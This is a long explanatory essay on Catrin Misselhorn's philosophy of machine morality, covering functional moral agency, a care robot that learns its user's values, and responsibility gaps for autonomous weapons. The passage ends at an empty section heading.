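# Catrin Misselhorn on artificial morality and artificial emotions

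## What does Misselhorn mean by a machine that is a moral agent?

Catrin Misselhorn is a philosopher at the University of Göttingen who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence. Her main claim is that some artificial systems stand between human beings and ordinary artifacts. They are not persons, but unlike a hammer, they take in a situation and act on it without anyone steering them. Some can even act morally, in a limited sense that she defines, though none is responsible for what it does.

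According to the University of Göttingen's *Prof. Dr. Catrin Misselhorn*, a profile page, she held the chair of philosophy of science and technology in Stuttgart from 2012 to 2019 and has been professor of philosophy in Göttingen since then. The publisher Reclam has brought out her three books on AI: *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("Basic Issues in Machine Ethics", 2018), *Künstliche Intelligenz und Empathie* ("Artificial Intelligence and Empathy", 2021) and *Künstliche Intelligenz – das Ende der Kunst?* ("Artificial Intelligence: The End of Art?", 2023). The current editions are the fifth (2022), the third (2024) and the fourth (2026), according to IfKI's *Alles nur Fake* (2026), a Hamburg institute's announcement of one of her lectures. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, presents all three books as studies of the same in-between position. (The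 essay carries the date Spring 2022, but the journal *Existenz* first published it on 22 February 2024, which is how it can cite a book from 2023.)

### Four kinds of agent, two scales

Artificial morality is the attempt to give machines the capacity to make moral decisions and act on them. The name copies "artificial intelligence", the attempt to model or simulate human cognitive abilities. Machine ethics is the branch of ethics concerned with whether artificial morality is possible, which moral standards such machines should follow, and whether anyone should build them.

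Older ethics of technology did not ask what a machine ought to decide. Philosophers who worried about nuclear power, for example, asked what it would do to people. Machines that work unsupervised raise the question of what they should decide even in simple cases. If a robot vacuum cleaner meets a ladybird on the carpet, should it suck the insect up or steer round it? The standard Roomba cannot recognise the problem, though researchers have tried to give a prototype an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account.

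To sort such cases Misselhorn uses a classification by the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of "ethical agent":

- Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch that reminds its owner of appointments is one.
- Implicit ethical agents have a moral value built into their construction, like the cockpit alarm that sounds when an aircraft comes too close to the ground. Vices count as well: a slot machine designed to keep people playing is an implicit immoral agent.
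- Explicit ethical agents recognise morally relevant information, process it and decide on that basis. A vacuum cleaner that spared ladybirds for the ladybirds' sake would be a very simple one.
- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts that are about something. So far only human beings qualify.

Misselhorn says "moral" where Moor says "ethical", and she doubts that the watch and the alarm should be called agents. The watch does good only through how people use it, and the alarm's merits come from its designers. She is interested in explicit moral agents, which she compares to Immanuel Kant's prudent merchant, who deals honestly because honesty is good for business. The merchant acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. Misselhorn argues that an explicit moral agent does slightly better than the merchant, since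 it has to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation as such. It still doesn't act from duty in Kant's sense, because it has no will and no inclinations for duty to overrule.

Misselhorn uses two scales, autonomy and intelligence, to judge which machines are agents. A system is autonomous if it operates without outside intervention, and more autonomous if it can also learn or change how it operates. This is a weaker sense of the word than Kant's, for whom autonomy meant setting one's own ends. Intelligence is the ability to reason about some domain. Animals, groups, people and programs all have a place on these scales, with a spider crossing a table near the bottom. Machines don't rank very high either. Misselhorn has compared their behaviour to a child's sailboat and human behaviour to a high-tech ship.

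In earlier work on machine ethics, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classified machines by their autonomy and ethical sensitivity, and called the middle range "functional morality". This category includes an aircraft autopilot, which has plenty of autonomy but hardly any ethical sensitivity, and MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, for which the reverse is true. Neither looks much like a moral agent, so Misselhorn sets a stricter condition, that the machine must in some sense act for moral reasons.

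### Who chooses the chess program's move?

Before Misselhorn discusses reasons, she has to address the objection most people think of first, which is that the machine's programmers make all of its decisions.

Misselhorn replies with the example of a chess program, which represents the position on the board, works out the legal moves, and calculates which is most likely to win. Its programmers wrote this procedure, but they did not choose the move. They couldn't have, because the program plays far better than they do. So the choice belongs to the program. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) strengthens the case with later systems. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional human champion at Go, AlphaZero learned without human games, and MuZero worked out even the rules for itself. An explicit moral agent would do with moral options what the chess program does with moves.

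Misselhorn raises an objection to this herself. The software determines what the program will do. Nobody can foresee the move, but that is a fact about what people know and may not make the program any freer. She answers that human beings would be in the same position if the laws of nature determined everything they did. People still couldn't predict or control one another's behaviour, but nobody would conclude that human beings aren't agents. She adds that chance wouldn't help, since a random event is no more an action than a determined one.

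The appeal to unpredictability works as a defence against determinism, but it is much weaker as a positive argument for agency. A double pendulum and the weather are also unpredictable, and neither of them acts. By Misselhorn's own remark about chance, the variety in a chatbot's answers is not evidence of agency either, so far as it comes from random sampling among likely next words. The chess program differs from the pendulum because its behaviour is directed at a goal and suited to reaching it, which is the other half of her description. Its unpredictability shows only that the programmers did not choose its moves just by writing the program.

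If unpredictability were part of the definition, whether a machine is an agent would depend on who is observing it. For example, a program might play simple endgames from a complete table of best moves. An engineer who can consult the table can foresee every move, while a beginner can't foresee any. It would be odd if the same program were an agent for the beginner and a mere tool for the engineer. Misselhorn could drop unpredictability from the definition and lose very little.

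### Reasons without a mind

On the standard account, which goes back to David Hume, a reason for acting consists of a belief and a pro-attitude, typically a desire, that marks something as worth bringing about. For example, someone walks to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes that the library has a copy. Moral reasons have the same structure. A utilitarian gives to charity because he holds that it is good to maximise pleasure and believes that this donation will produce the best balance of pleasure over pain.

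Daniel Dennett has a lenient test for whether a machine has beliefs and desires. If treating a chess computer as though it wants to win helps people predict its moves, then it is what he calls an intentional system, whether or not anything inside it deserves the name "belief". Misselhorn thinks this test makes it too easy for a machine to count as a moral agent. It also gives engineers nothing to work with, since the machine remains a black box.

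Jerry Fodor, at the other end, holds that thinking is computation over symbols with an internal structure, a "language of thought", so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can recombine the parts and think that Mary loves John. A machine that met this standard would have an architecture close to that of a human mind, and Misselhorn considers the standard too demanding for anyone trying to build a moral agent. John Searle doubts that computation could ever be enough for thinking. He imagines himself in a room, using a rule book to match Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He gives people outside sensible answers in Chinese without understanding any of it.

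Misselhorn takes a position in between. Even if Searle is right that machines have no real mental states, they may still have internal states that function like beliefs and desires. She calls these quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix comes from Kendall Walton, who wrote of the "quasi-emotions" of readers who weep for Anna Karenina while knowing that she never existed. Those readers have the feeling without the belief that goes with it, whereas the machine's states have the functional role without any feeling. The machine's states also have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about something because programmers and users take them to be, just as ink on a page is about apples because people read it that way. She holds that this is enough for functional moral agency.

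One merit of the middle position is that it requires looking inside the machine for states that play the right role, rather than judging by good behaviour alone. How closely a state must match that role depends, Misselhorn says, on which version of functionalism one adopts (functionalism being the family of theories that define mental states by what they do). The simplest version requires only a table of instructions of the form "in state *S*, given input *I*, produce output *O* and go into state *S′*", which even a vending machine has. A version that describes the roles at the level of neurons would exclude nearly every existing machine. Between these extremes, "quasi-belief" can be defined quite broadly, and whether a present-day language model has any quasi-beliefs will depend a good deal on the definition.

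### The last chatbot on Earth

Misselhorn limits functional moral agency in two ways. First, it covers only the cognitive side of morality, and includes emotions only to the extent that engineers can model their functions without the feelings. No machine so far feels compassion, or guilt after doing wrong. Second, a machine is a functional moral agent only relative to human purposes and interpretations, while a human being is a full moral agent intrinsically.

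She illustrates this with a chatbot designed to notice when someone is in a mental crisis and offer help, which she counts as a basic case of functional moral agency. If humanity died out and the chatbot kept running, she says, it would stop being a moral agent, because nobody would be left to grant it that status or to read the pixels on its display as words. The last surviving human would still be a full moral agent.

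In her 2024 article on care, Misselhorn makes the same point about ChatGPT. Its output has meaning only "in a parasitic way", because the meaning comes from the people who speak the language. ChatGPT has never encountered an apple, but its users can take "apples are healthy" to mean that apples are healthy. People call ChatGPT a dialogue partner, and they may similarly call a machine with the right features a moral agent. Many models now take in photographs as well as text, so the apple is no longer the best example. Her main point doesn't depend on it, though, because a model trained on captioned pictures still gets its words from people who already meant something by them.

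A status can depend on human practice and still be real. Money is money only because people treat it as such, yet it buys bread. Calling a machine moral is also not enough to make it a moral agent, since it needs the relevant features too. The extinction story removes both the people who interpret the chatbot and the people it could help, so Misselhorn's own vacuum cleaner example is a better test. If humanity vanished and the ethically improved Roomba kept running, it would still steer round ladybirds because its program gives weight to their lives. The ladybirds would survive as before, and the internal states that produced the detour would be the same. On Misselhorn's view the machine would nonetheless have stopped being a moral agent, which is much harder to accept here than in the chatbot's case.

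One problem is that Misselhorn conflates two kinds of dependence. The meaning of words on a screen plausibly depends on readers, but once someone has fixed which causal roles count, whether a state plays one of them does not. Choosing a version of functionalism is a choice of theory and doesn't change how the machine works. The thought experiment therefore supports her claim about derived intentionality more than her broader claim that functional agency itself depends on an audience.

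### Agency without consciousness

Some philosophers would object to a much earlier step in Misselhorn's argument. Kenneth Einar Himma has argued that every element of moral agency presupposes consciousness, so a machine could be a moral agent only if it could be conscious. For him, a moral agent is a being that others can hold accountable, and it makes little sense to hold something accountable if it can't experience being blamed.

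Misselhorn agrees that machines are not responsible for what they do, because responsibility requires consciousness, free will and intentionality, and machines lack all three. She rejects only the step from "not responsible" to "not a moral agent", because she thinks agency comes in degrees. The disagreement is partly about the term "moral agent", which Himma uses for those who can answer for what they do and Misselhorn uses for anything that decides by processing moral considerations.

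Misselhorn's use of "moral agent" marks a real difference. Neither a child-safety lock nor a system that weighs a patient's privacy against the risk of a fall bears responsibility, but only the second requires someone to decide how it should weigh competing concerns. However, the term sounds like praise and may tempt people to blame or trust the machine. Misselhorn argues that trust belongs to relationships in which one party can betray the other, so people can at most rely on a functional moral agent. She also warns against using the phrase "artificial morality" to gain undeserved acceptance for machines.

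It is harder to explain why borrowed intentionality should be enough for agency but not for responsibility. Free will can't explain the difference by itself. Misselhorn has already said that determinism is no bar to agency, and many philosophers believe that people can be free in a deterministic world if they act on their own reasons. A machine that acts on its quasi-reasons then seems to be a candidate for responsibility too. If it is still not responsible, that must be because it lacks consciousness, or the ability to reflect on its reasons and justify them. The second explanation looks less secure than it did. In the care article, Misselhorn places functional moral agents at what the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg called the conventional level of moral reasoning, where one follows given norms without questioning them, but chatbots now produce criticism of moral norms on request. She can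 answer that producing a justification isn't the same as having one, but that answer again depends on consciousness. Anyone who thinks a being without consciousness could act for moral reasons, and even be responsible, will want an argument at this point.

### Agents or processes?

The philosopher Jörg Noller has a different objection. In *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity* (2022), he says he thinks Misselhorn is wrong to look for the agent in a device. He proposes understanding artificial intelligence instead as a set of processes that work within virtual realities and run through everyday life. In his view, its functions don't exist independently of the people who set their goals, and its data come from those same people, so using it is an indirect way of relating to oneself. He calls this an "interobjective" account. Once we see AI as part of the human lifeworld (the world of ordinary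 practice), he says, the question of whether it is a subject or an agent no longer arises.

In *Artificial Systems*, a short reply in the same issue of *Existenz*, Misselhorn (2022) admits to sharpening his view to make it a real alternative to hers. She answers that questions of responsibility arise only for agents, never for impersonal processes, so dissolving agents into processes has serious ethical drawbacks. Perhaps everything is process at the level of fundamental physics, she argues, but in the lifeworld people constantly distinguish between someone who acts and a thing that doesn't. She thinks the seamless merging he describes could happen only in virtual reality, where programmers decide how soft boundaries are, and she suspects that it would eventually lead to brain–computer interfaces or uploaded minds.

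Misselhorn's point about responsibility is less decisive than it looks, because on her own account artificial agents bear none, so calling them agents doesn't identify who is responsible. Noller holds that human beings set the goals, and he could say that they are responsible for the results. Her scheme is more useful when that answer fails because a machine does harm that no human being intended, foresaw or could control. Such a case is hard even to describe in a theory that treats machines only as extensions of their users.

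One of Noller's points has grown stronger since he made it. Misselhorn's examples are mostly things one can point to, such as a vacuum cleaner or a chess computer. A large language model runs in many conversations at once, often as several copies working on one task, so the agent could be the trained model, a running copy, or the whole team of copies. Misselhorn's scales of autonomy and intelligence don't help to choose among these, because they only rank a candidate that someone has already picked out.

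### The same argument about art

Misselhorn's work on art shows how much weight she puts on responsibility. According to IfKI's announcement of her lecture in Hamburg, set for 17 September 2026, she argues that authorship is necessary for something to be an artwork, and that it also determines which artwork the thing is and what value it has as art. Authorship depends on aesthetic responsibility, which means that someone answers for the work being as it is. An AI system can be an aesthetic agent because it makes aesthetic choices, but it cannot bear that responsibility, so it is never an author, alone or jointly with people. A human artist who uses AI and answers for the result can still be one. The objects an AI system produces by itself are "fake art", which nobody could tell from artworks by looking or listening.

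*Just Fake* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog that makes the same case, explains the term through two artworks that look like everyday objects, *Fountain* and Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* (1964). AI images are the reverse, since they look like artworks but are not. We can't tell whether a generated painting is art just by looking at it, as we couldn't with Warhol's boxes.

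The parallel between morality and art is close, but it fails in one respect. A machine that reminds someone to take her pills helps her even if nobody answers for the reminder, and Misselhorn doesn't call this help fake. With art, however, she thinks that without an author there is no art. That depends entirely on her premise that art needs an author who bears responsibility, which is open to dispute. Vlaad (2026), in a doctoral thesis at Queen's University in Canada, argues that some AI-generated images do count as artworks on contemporary accounts of art, and that it makes more sense to call the popular ones bad art than to say they aren't art. On this view a critic can fault such a picture as a failed artwork, whereas for Misselhorn it isn't an artwork at all.

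## How would a care robot learn its user's moral values?

A functional moral agent needs a source of moral standards. Misselhorn develops her answer in most detail for a robot that looks after a frail older person at home. The robot would bring food and medicine, help its user out of bed and react if she fell. Some of these tasks raise moral questions when nobody else is there to settle them. For example, if the user hasn't moved for an hour, the robot has to decide whether to speak to her, ring her daughter or leave her in peace.

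### Rules, examples, or both

Misselhorn follows Wallach and Allen in dividing the ways to build moral capacities into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. Each approach combines a method of software design with a view of what morality is.

A top-down system starts from a principle, such as the utilitarian rule of maximising utility or Kant's categorical imperative. The programmers specify the feature that makes an action right, and the machine works out which of its options has that feature and acts on the result. This approach suits ethical theories in which moral thinking consists of applying principles to cases.

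The main objection to top-down systems is the frame problem. It began as a technical puzzle in logic-based AI, where a description of what an action changes did not entail that everything else stays the same. Researchers have largely solved that puzzle, but a philosophical version remains. Any new fact may bear on a decision, and no general rule can specify in advance which facts will matter. For example, a robot that only follows the rule "Give the tablet at eight" would give a second dose if a visiting nurse had already given the tablet. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons conclude that exceptionless principles can capture part of morality but not all of it. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, accepts this but doesn't treat the frame problem as fatal, since a robot with a narrow job needs principles only for that job. Choosing a principle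 is also difficult, because neither philosophers nor the public agree on one.

A bottom-up system learns from examples, typically as a neural network trained on human moral judgments. It suits moral particularism, the view that there are no strict moral principles and that good judgment means noticing what matters in each situation. Misselhorn objects that nobody can say exactly when such a system has learned to judge morally, or how it will develop afterwards. Its behaviour is hard to predict, which puts users at risk. People also have difficulty reconstructing its reasons, and she thinks they should be able to inspect the basis of a machine's moral decisions. In 2019 she wanted to confine bottom-up systems to the laboratory. By 2024 she said, more mildly, that there are reasons to doubt whether purely bottom-up systems are suitable for care.

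In a hybrid system, the designers fix a framework of values in advance, and the system learns how to weigh them. Misselhorn prefers this approach for care at home, but not for every machine. A self-driving car, for example, endangers people who never agreed to its owner's values.

### The Andersons' rule

Misselhorn developed her design largely in response to the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. Their first program, Jeremy, was a utilitarian adviser named after Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action would affect, the user entered how pleasant the result would be (from −2 to +2) and how likely it was (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers and added up the products. The Andersons gave up on utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five. They turned to W. D. Ross, who held that there are several "prima facie"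 duties, each binding unless a stronger duty outweighs it. Ross relied on intuition to settle conflicts between duties, so the Andersons still needed a procedure that a machine could follow.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, looked for a rule to settle one kind of conflict. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and the carer must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. Three duties are at stake: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (doing good). Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. This kind of conflict has 18 possible case profiles. The team took its answers from its own ethicist and the work of two others. It gave the program the answers to four cases, and the program derived a rule from them by inductive logic programming,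 which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The rule then agreed with the ethicists on the other 14.

According to the rule, one option is better than another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy.
- It scores at least 1 point higher on non-maleficence and no more than 2 lower on autonomy.
- It scores at least 3 points higher on beneficence and no more than 2 lower on autonomy.
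- It scores no more than 1 point lower on non-maleficence, 3 lower on beneficence and 1 lower on autonomy.

Under the rule, a carer should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and the patient would either suffer some harm or lose a great benefit. Misselhorn describes it as a rule for when to "override" a patient, which is too strong, because the carer could only accept the refusal or try again, not force treatment.

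Misselhorn illustrates the scoring with a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. He understands the consequences, and the complications he risks are not too serious. Accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for non-maleficence and −1 for beneficence, while continuing to persuade him scores −1, +1 and +1. An unweighted sum favours persuasion by 1 to 0, but the learned rule favours accepting his refusal because that option is 3 points ahead on autonomy. In the original example from Anderson and colleagues, the infection would probably kill the patient, and the rule still favours accepting his refusal.

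Anderson and colleagues say that simple weights are not expressive enough to replace a rule, and two of their training cases show why. Let *a*, *n* and *b* be the weights of autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. In the case of the fatal infection, accepting the refusal is 3 points ahead on autonomy and 4 behind on each of the other duties, so it wins only if 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*). In another case, a man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy and refuses chemotherapy that would give him some extra months. The ethicists would try again to persuade him. Persuading is 2 points behind on autonomy and 2 ahead on each of the others, so it wins only if *n* + *b* > *a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. The ethicists had in mind something closer to a threshold, where a refusal is final only if it is informed.

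### Why not leave it to the experts?

Misselhorn's most basic criticism of this work is that it relies on experts in ethics. John Rawls argued that people who reason carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about moral questions, and he called this reasonable pluralism. Its causes include conflicting evidence, vague moral concepts, and the different experience that people bring to weighing the same considerations. Rawls still thought that moral judgments could be justified. But Misselhorn argues that if careful people disagree, they have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right is especially strong when a decision mainly affects the person making it. Experts who settled the moral questions in someone's care without her would be treating her paternalistically. The Andersons later tried giving some weight to public opinion, but Misselhorn thinks this only adds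 the majority's judgment to that of the experts.

She also thinks three duties are too few. They don't distinguish physical health from mental well-being, and it isn't clear that they cover dignity, privacy, company or play. Finally, once the program has learned a rule, it applies that rule rigidly to every patient.

The charge of paternalism applies more to the Andersons' method than to the resulting rule, which lets an informed patient refuse even a life-saving drug. The rule's rigidity is a more serious problem. The rule treats two patients alike if their cases have the same scores, even if one wants to be left alone once she has said no and the other would be glad afterwards that someone kept pressing her.

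### The moral avatar

Misselhorn's alternative is a hybrid system. She takes its fixed framework from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which lists what human beings need in order to flourish and are morally entitled to. The list includes life, bodily health, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. Older people may weigh these things differently from the young, and from one another, so she wants to ask them. Her 2019 paper sets out four steps:

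1. Researchers interview older people about what matters to them in care and sort the answers with the help of the capabilities approach.
2. They write everyday scenarios in which these values conflict. Constant medical monitoring, for example, may protect a person's health at the cost of her privacy.
3. Programmers translate the scenarios into algorithms, so that the system can recognise the values at stake and respond to a user's priorities.
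4. In a training phase, the user chooses between options in a range of scenarios. The system infers which values she cherishes and how she ranks them, and applies this profile to new cases.

The system keeps learning after the training phase. The user can judge its decisions, and it adjusts her profile accordingly. In her 2024 article, Misselhorn adds that the user must be able to override any decision at any time. The system should also monitor itself and switch itself off if it becomes unsafe. Ideally, it would be a "moral avatar", a representation or extension of its user's moral character.

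The antibiotic case shows what difference a profile could make. The weights below are invented for illustration. Misselhorn gives no formula, and she doubts that all such values can be turned into numbers and offset against each other.

| Weights (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence) | Accept | Persuade | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who favours autonomy: 3, 1, 1 | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 | −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 | Accept the refusal |
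| User who favours health: 1, 2, 2 | 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 | −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 | Keep persuading |

The facts and the scores are the same for both users, and only their priorities differ. The Andersons' rule lacks the flexibility to account for this difference.

Misselhorn still needs to explain how the weighing works. A ranking alone is not enough, because if autonomy always came before health, the robot would have to accept a serious danger to avoid a trivial annoyance. Weights work better, but as the two training cases showed, they can't express the view, probably held by many users, that an informed refusal is final and a confused one is not. The avatar would also have to learn thresholds and exceptions, which would require more scenarios and a longer training phase.

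Another problem is that the user can't override her profile in the situations where it matters most. The override works well when she is awake and annoyed by a reminder. But if she is lying motionless on the floor, the robot has to decide how long to wait before calling for help, and it will wait longer if she ranked autonomy high. She may have had a stroke and be unable to correct that decision.

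Another difficulty is that users may have what Nussbaum calls adaptive preferences, which people form under bad conditions. Some old people, for example, feel useless and believe that they don't deserve good care. To address this, Misselhorn proposes discussing such views with ethicists in focus groups while researchers are drawing up the list of values. But each user ranks the values later, in the training phase, so a woman who thinks she is a burden could still rank her own health last, and her avatar would then neglect it.

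Misselhorn restricts the system to physically frail people who can still make basic decisions about their lives. They want to stay at home, and either can't afford a human carer or don't want one there. The system is not meant for care homes or for people with cognitive impairments. But some users will develop dementia after the training phase, and someone will then have to decide whether the robot should keep using the old profile or continue learning from a user it was not designed for.

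The design remains a proposal. In 2019 Misselhorn wrote that nobody had yet carried out such an approach. In her 2024 article she reports no trial of the avatar and writes that robot servants for the home exist as prototypes but are not on the market. The Andersons have taken their work further. They used their approach in EthEl, a program that reminds people to take medicine and works out when a missed dose is serious enough to tell a doctor, and later in Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. *METHAD*, another medical ethics adviser, also starts from bioethical principles, but it represents each case as a network of causally linked factors. Ordinary physical care may be harder to automate than advice. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, quotes a caregiver in Suzhou whose nursing home had tried a robot for toileting. Users had to lie still in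 one position, the machine rubbed their skin, and the staff ended up doing the job themselves.

### Is autonomy the right aim?

Misselhorn argues for the avatar mainly because it would protect its user's autonomy, perhaps better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own moral views. A robot could also be paternalistic, for instance by insisting on a healthy diet. She thinks a system that follows the user's own ranking is the least likely to be paternalistic.

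A Kantian might object that people give up part of their dignity when they hand moral decisions to a machine. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only where the user could not have decided herself, as when she is about to forget her medicine. A robot she controlled remotely would not help in such cases. Training the avatar also requires the user to think about her values, which is why Misselhorn prefers explicit scenarios to a system that infers values by watching behaviour. Watching might also violate the user's privacy before the system learns that she values it.

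In *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2015) makes the more fundamental objection that good care requires the patient to accept some vulnerability and dependence on other people. Some people are so attached to their independence that they would rather depend entirely on a machine than on another person. In his view, they risk losing the dignity they hoped to preserve, because refusing human care denies the social side of human life. Misselhorn answers that this view is patronising because it doesn't treat an old person's wish for self-determination as a genuine moral claim.

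Her answer is a good defence of the user's right to choose, but Coeckelbergh also holds that good care must respect autonomy. His claim is about what makes care good, and a person can have the right to choose something that is bad for her. He objects to machines in care only to the extent that they appear to take over the carer's role. A user who sees the avatar as an extension of herself might not see it as a replacement nurse, so his position and Misselhorn's may be closer than either of them suggests.

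Li proposes keeping autonomy as a central value but understanding it in terms of a person's relationships. The avatar would then give some weight to the daughter's wish to know whether her mother has fallen. Misselhorn deliberately leaves relatives out because she thinks the person receiving care should decide what values govern it.

Misselhorn accepts that a care robot must not lead to isolation, which is a real danger where carers are an old person's only company. She says nobody should be forced to use one, and she suggests letting more care workers migrate to the countries that need them. But by her own description, some users would buy the robot because they can't afford a human carer. Nobody forces them in the ordinary sense, but the robot could learn little from their choice about how they would rank autonomy and company if they could afford both.

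### Have language models answered her objections?

Language models now offer a test of Misselhorn's doubts about bottom-up learning. Delphi's developers, for example, trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgments. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, most of these came from educated crowd workers in the United States, so Delphi learned the morality of one group. The survey also reports that language models' moral judgments vary with the prompt's language, persona and framing. Larger models come close to average human preferences in some dilemmas, but their preferences are almost all-or-nothing where people's are more graded. All this supports her worry about predictability, since a care robot shouldn't become stricter about medicine because its user has switched from German to Turkish.

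Her claim about opacity needs more qualification. In 2019 she wrote that a bottom-up system has no component one could point to as embodying its moral capacities. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) studied 14 models, using 73 pairs of closely matched prompts that ended in "is morally". In every model it found attention heads, small units that pass information between words, that influence the moral answer. Copying a head's output from one prompt of a pair into the other shifted the answer. These heads are components one could point to, but they might also influence judgments about bad manners or risky shortcuts, and the paper designs further experiments to test this. Even a full account of the heads would not give an old person at home a reason she could understand and dispute.

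Most current chatbots are hybrids of a sort rather than purely bottom-up systems. Their developers train them on human text and human ratings, and often on written principles as well. But the principles shape the same opaque network as the rest of the training, whereas the user of a moral avatar could in principle read her own profile and correct it.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, make more of the learning process visible. They wrote 300 scenarios in which someone kills, deceives or breaks the law, and 101 participants responded to them with blame, support or neither. Their system, COMETH, uses a language model to interpret the scenarios and groups them by the pattern of people's judgments to learn in which contexts an action is acceptable. It agreed with the majority's judgment about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as a language model asked directly.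 This is some evidence for hybrid designs, though 60% is low for a robot that gives people medicine. The system also learns what most people think, which is the standard Misselhorn rejected when the Andersons turned to public opinion. An avatar would have to learn from one person, and few users would be willing to judge 300 scenarios.

A language model could still help identify when an everyday situation involves privacy or health, which is the part of her design that she says least about. The system would then weigh those values using a profile that the user can read. Some of the opacity would remain, because the weight the user gave to privacy has no effect if the model fails to identify a camera in the bathroom as a privacy issue.

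## Which decisions does she say machines should not make?

Misselhorn is willing to let a care robot make moral decisions because they mainly affect the person whose values it follows. Misselhorn (2019), in *Roboterethik* ("Robot Ethics"), a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, sets out three guidelines for machines in general:

1. Artificial systems should promote people's self-determination and not interfere with it.
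2. They should not decide over human life and death.
3. Human beings must always keep control and take responsibility for what the machines do.

Misselhorn later specified that people must take responsibility in a substantial sense, since signing or pressing a button can be an empty gesture.

Taken literally, the second guideline would rule out Misselhorn's own care robot, since the user may die if the robot waits too long to call for help. But her arguments for it concern machines that injure or kill people on purpose, and her main example is autonomous weapons.

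### Could a machine obey the laws of war better than a soldier?

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack their targets without human intervention. One fairly simple example is the Harpy, a missile that hovers over enemy territory until it picks up a particular radar signal, then dives at the source (Kunkel 2021, *Autoregulative Waffensysteme*). The missile can't easily tell whether the signal comes from a military site, a house or a hospital.

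The roboticist Ronald Arkin wants to give such weapons an ethics module so that they obey the laws of war. It applies four principles:

- Discrimination: attack only combatants and military targets.
- Military necessity: attack them only if this promises some military advantage.
- Humanity: keep unnecessary suffering and harm to bystanders to a minimum.
- Proportionality: use means that are in proportion to the purpose.

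Arkin argues that a machine could follow these principles better than soldiers do because it feels no fear, anger or frustration. It also doesn't need to shoot early to save itself, so it can let a possible threat come closer and judge it better. He expects fewer civilian deaths and atrocities.

His design includes a "responsibility advisor", which tells the operators before a mission that they are morally responsible for it and asks them to accept this by entering their names and duty numbers. One person can call off an attack that the system has chosen, but ordering an attack that the system has rejected requires a second person's authorisation.

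Misselhorn asks whether it would be wrong to let machines make decisions about killing in war, even if they might follow the rules better than people. She assumes for the sake of argument that such killing can be permissible, and she sets aside doubts like those Leveringhaus (2022) raises in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*. He finds it hard to see how a machine could ever tell combatants from civilians, and suggests that armed forces may prefer weapons that target tanks, missiles or submarines, which are easier to identify.

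### Who answers for a robot's war crime?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that we would normally call a war crime. He holds that killing in war is permissible only if someone bears responsibility for it. On his account, a responsibility gap arises when a weapon breaks the laws of war and three conditions hold:

- Nobody intentionally programmed or manipulated it to break them.
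- Nobody could foresee that it would.
- Nobody had control over it once the operation had started.

The people involved then lack intention, knowledge and control, and the machine cannot be responsible either. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons. An army could insist on blaming the officer who sent the weapon, but in a passage that Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes, Sparrow objects that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". (Misselhorn credits Sparrow with the term "responsibility gap", but Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, trace it to a 2004 article by Matthias.)

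Misselhorn doesn't think Arkin's responsibility advisor solves the problem, even though it always supplies a person who has accepted responsibility and can stop the attack. The programmers wrote the algorithms that largely determine what the weapon does, so it seems unfair to put the whole burden on an operator who merely failed to stop it. He also may not be able to judge the attack, because he gets his information from the system itself. Since the system has passed a series of quality checks, he has some reason to trust its judgment over his own doubts. And a person who has watched a screen for hours probably can't make the right decision within seconds. Such an operator has formally accepted responsibility but lacks the knowledge and control that real responsibility requires. Misselhorn thinks the problem can arise even when a person approves every attack.

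Other philosophers look for the responsible person higher up. Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. The blank check has the same problem as Arkin's button, because agreeing to take the blame is different from being to blame. A general who accepts responsibility in advance knows even less about the particular attack than the operator does.

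Leveringhaus has a better reply. The people who deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may behave in ways they can't predict, and they choose to impose that risk on everyone nearby. Suppose a commander orders several thousand attacks, knowing that about one in a thousand will hit civilians by mistake. He can foresee that some will go wrong, even if he can't tell which. It would be strange to say that nobody is responsible for those deaths.

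This reply leaves a smaller gap in cases where the risk was low and worth taking, so that nobody did wrong by deploying the weapon. Leveringhaus points out that states can still make amends. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians after one of its soldiers, Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage. But Sparrow asks for a person who is answerable for the killing, and compensation doesn't provide one.

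### The naked soldier

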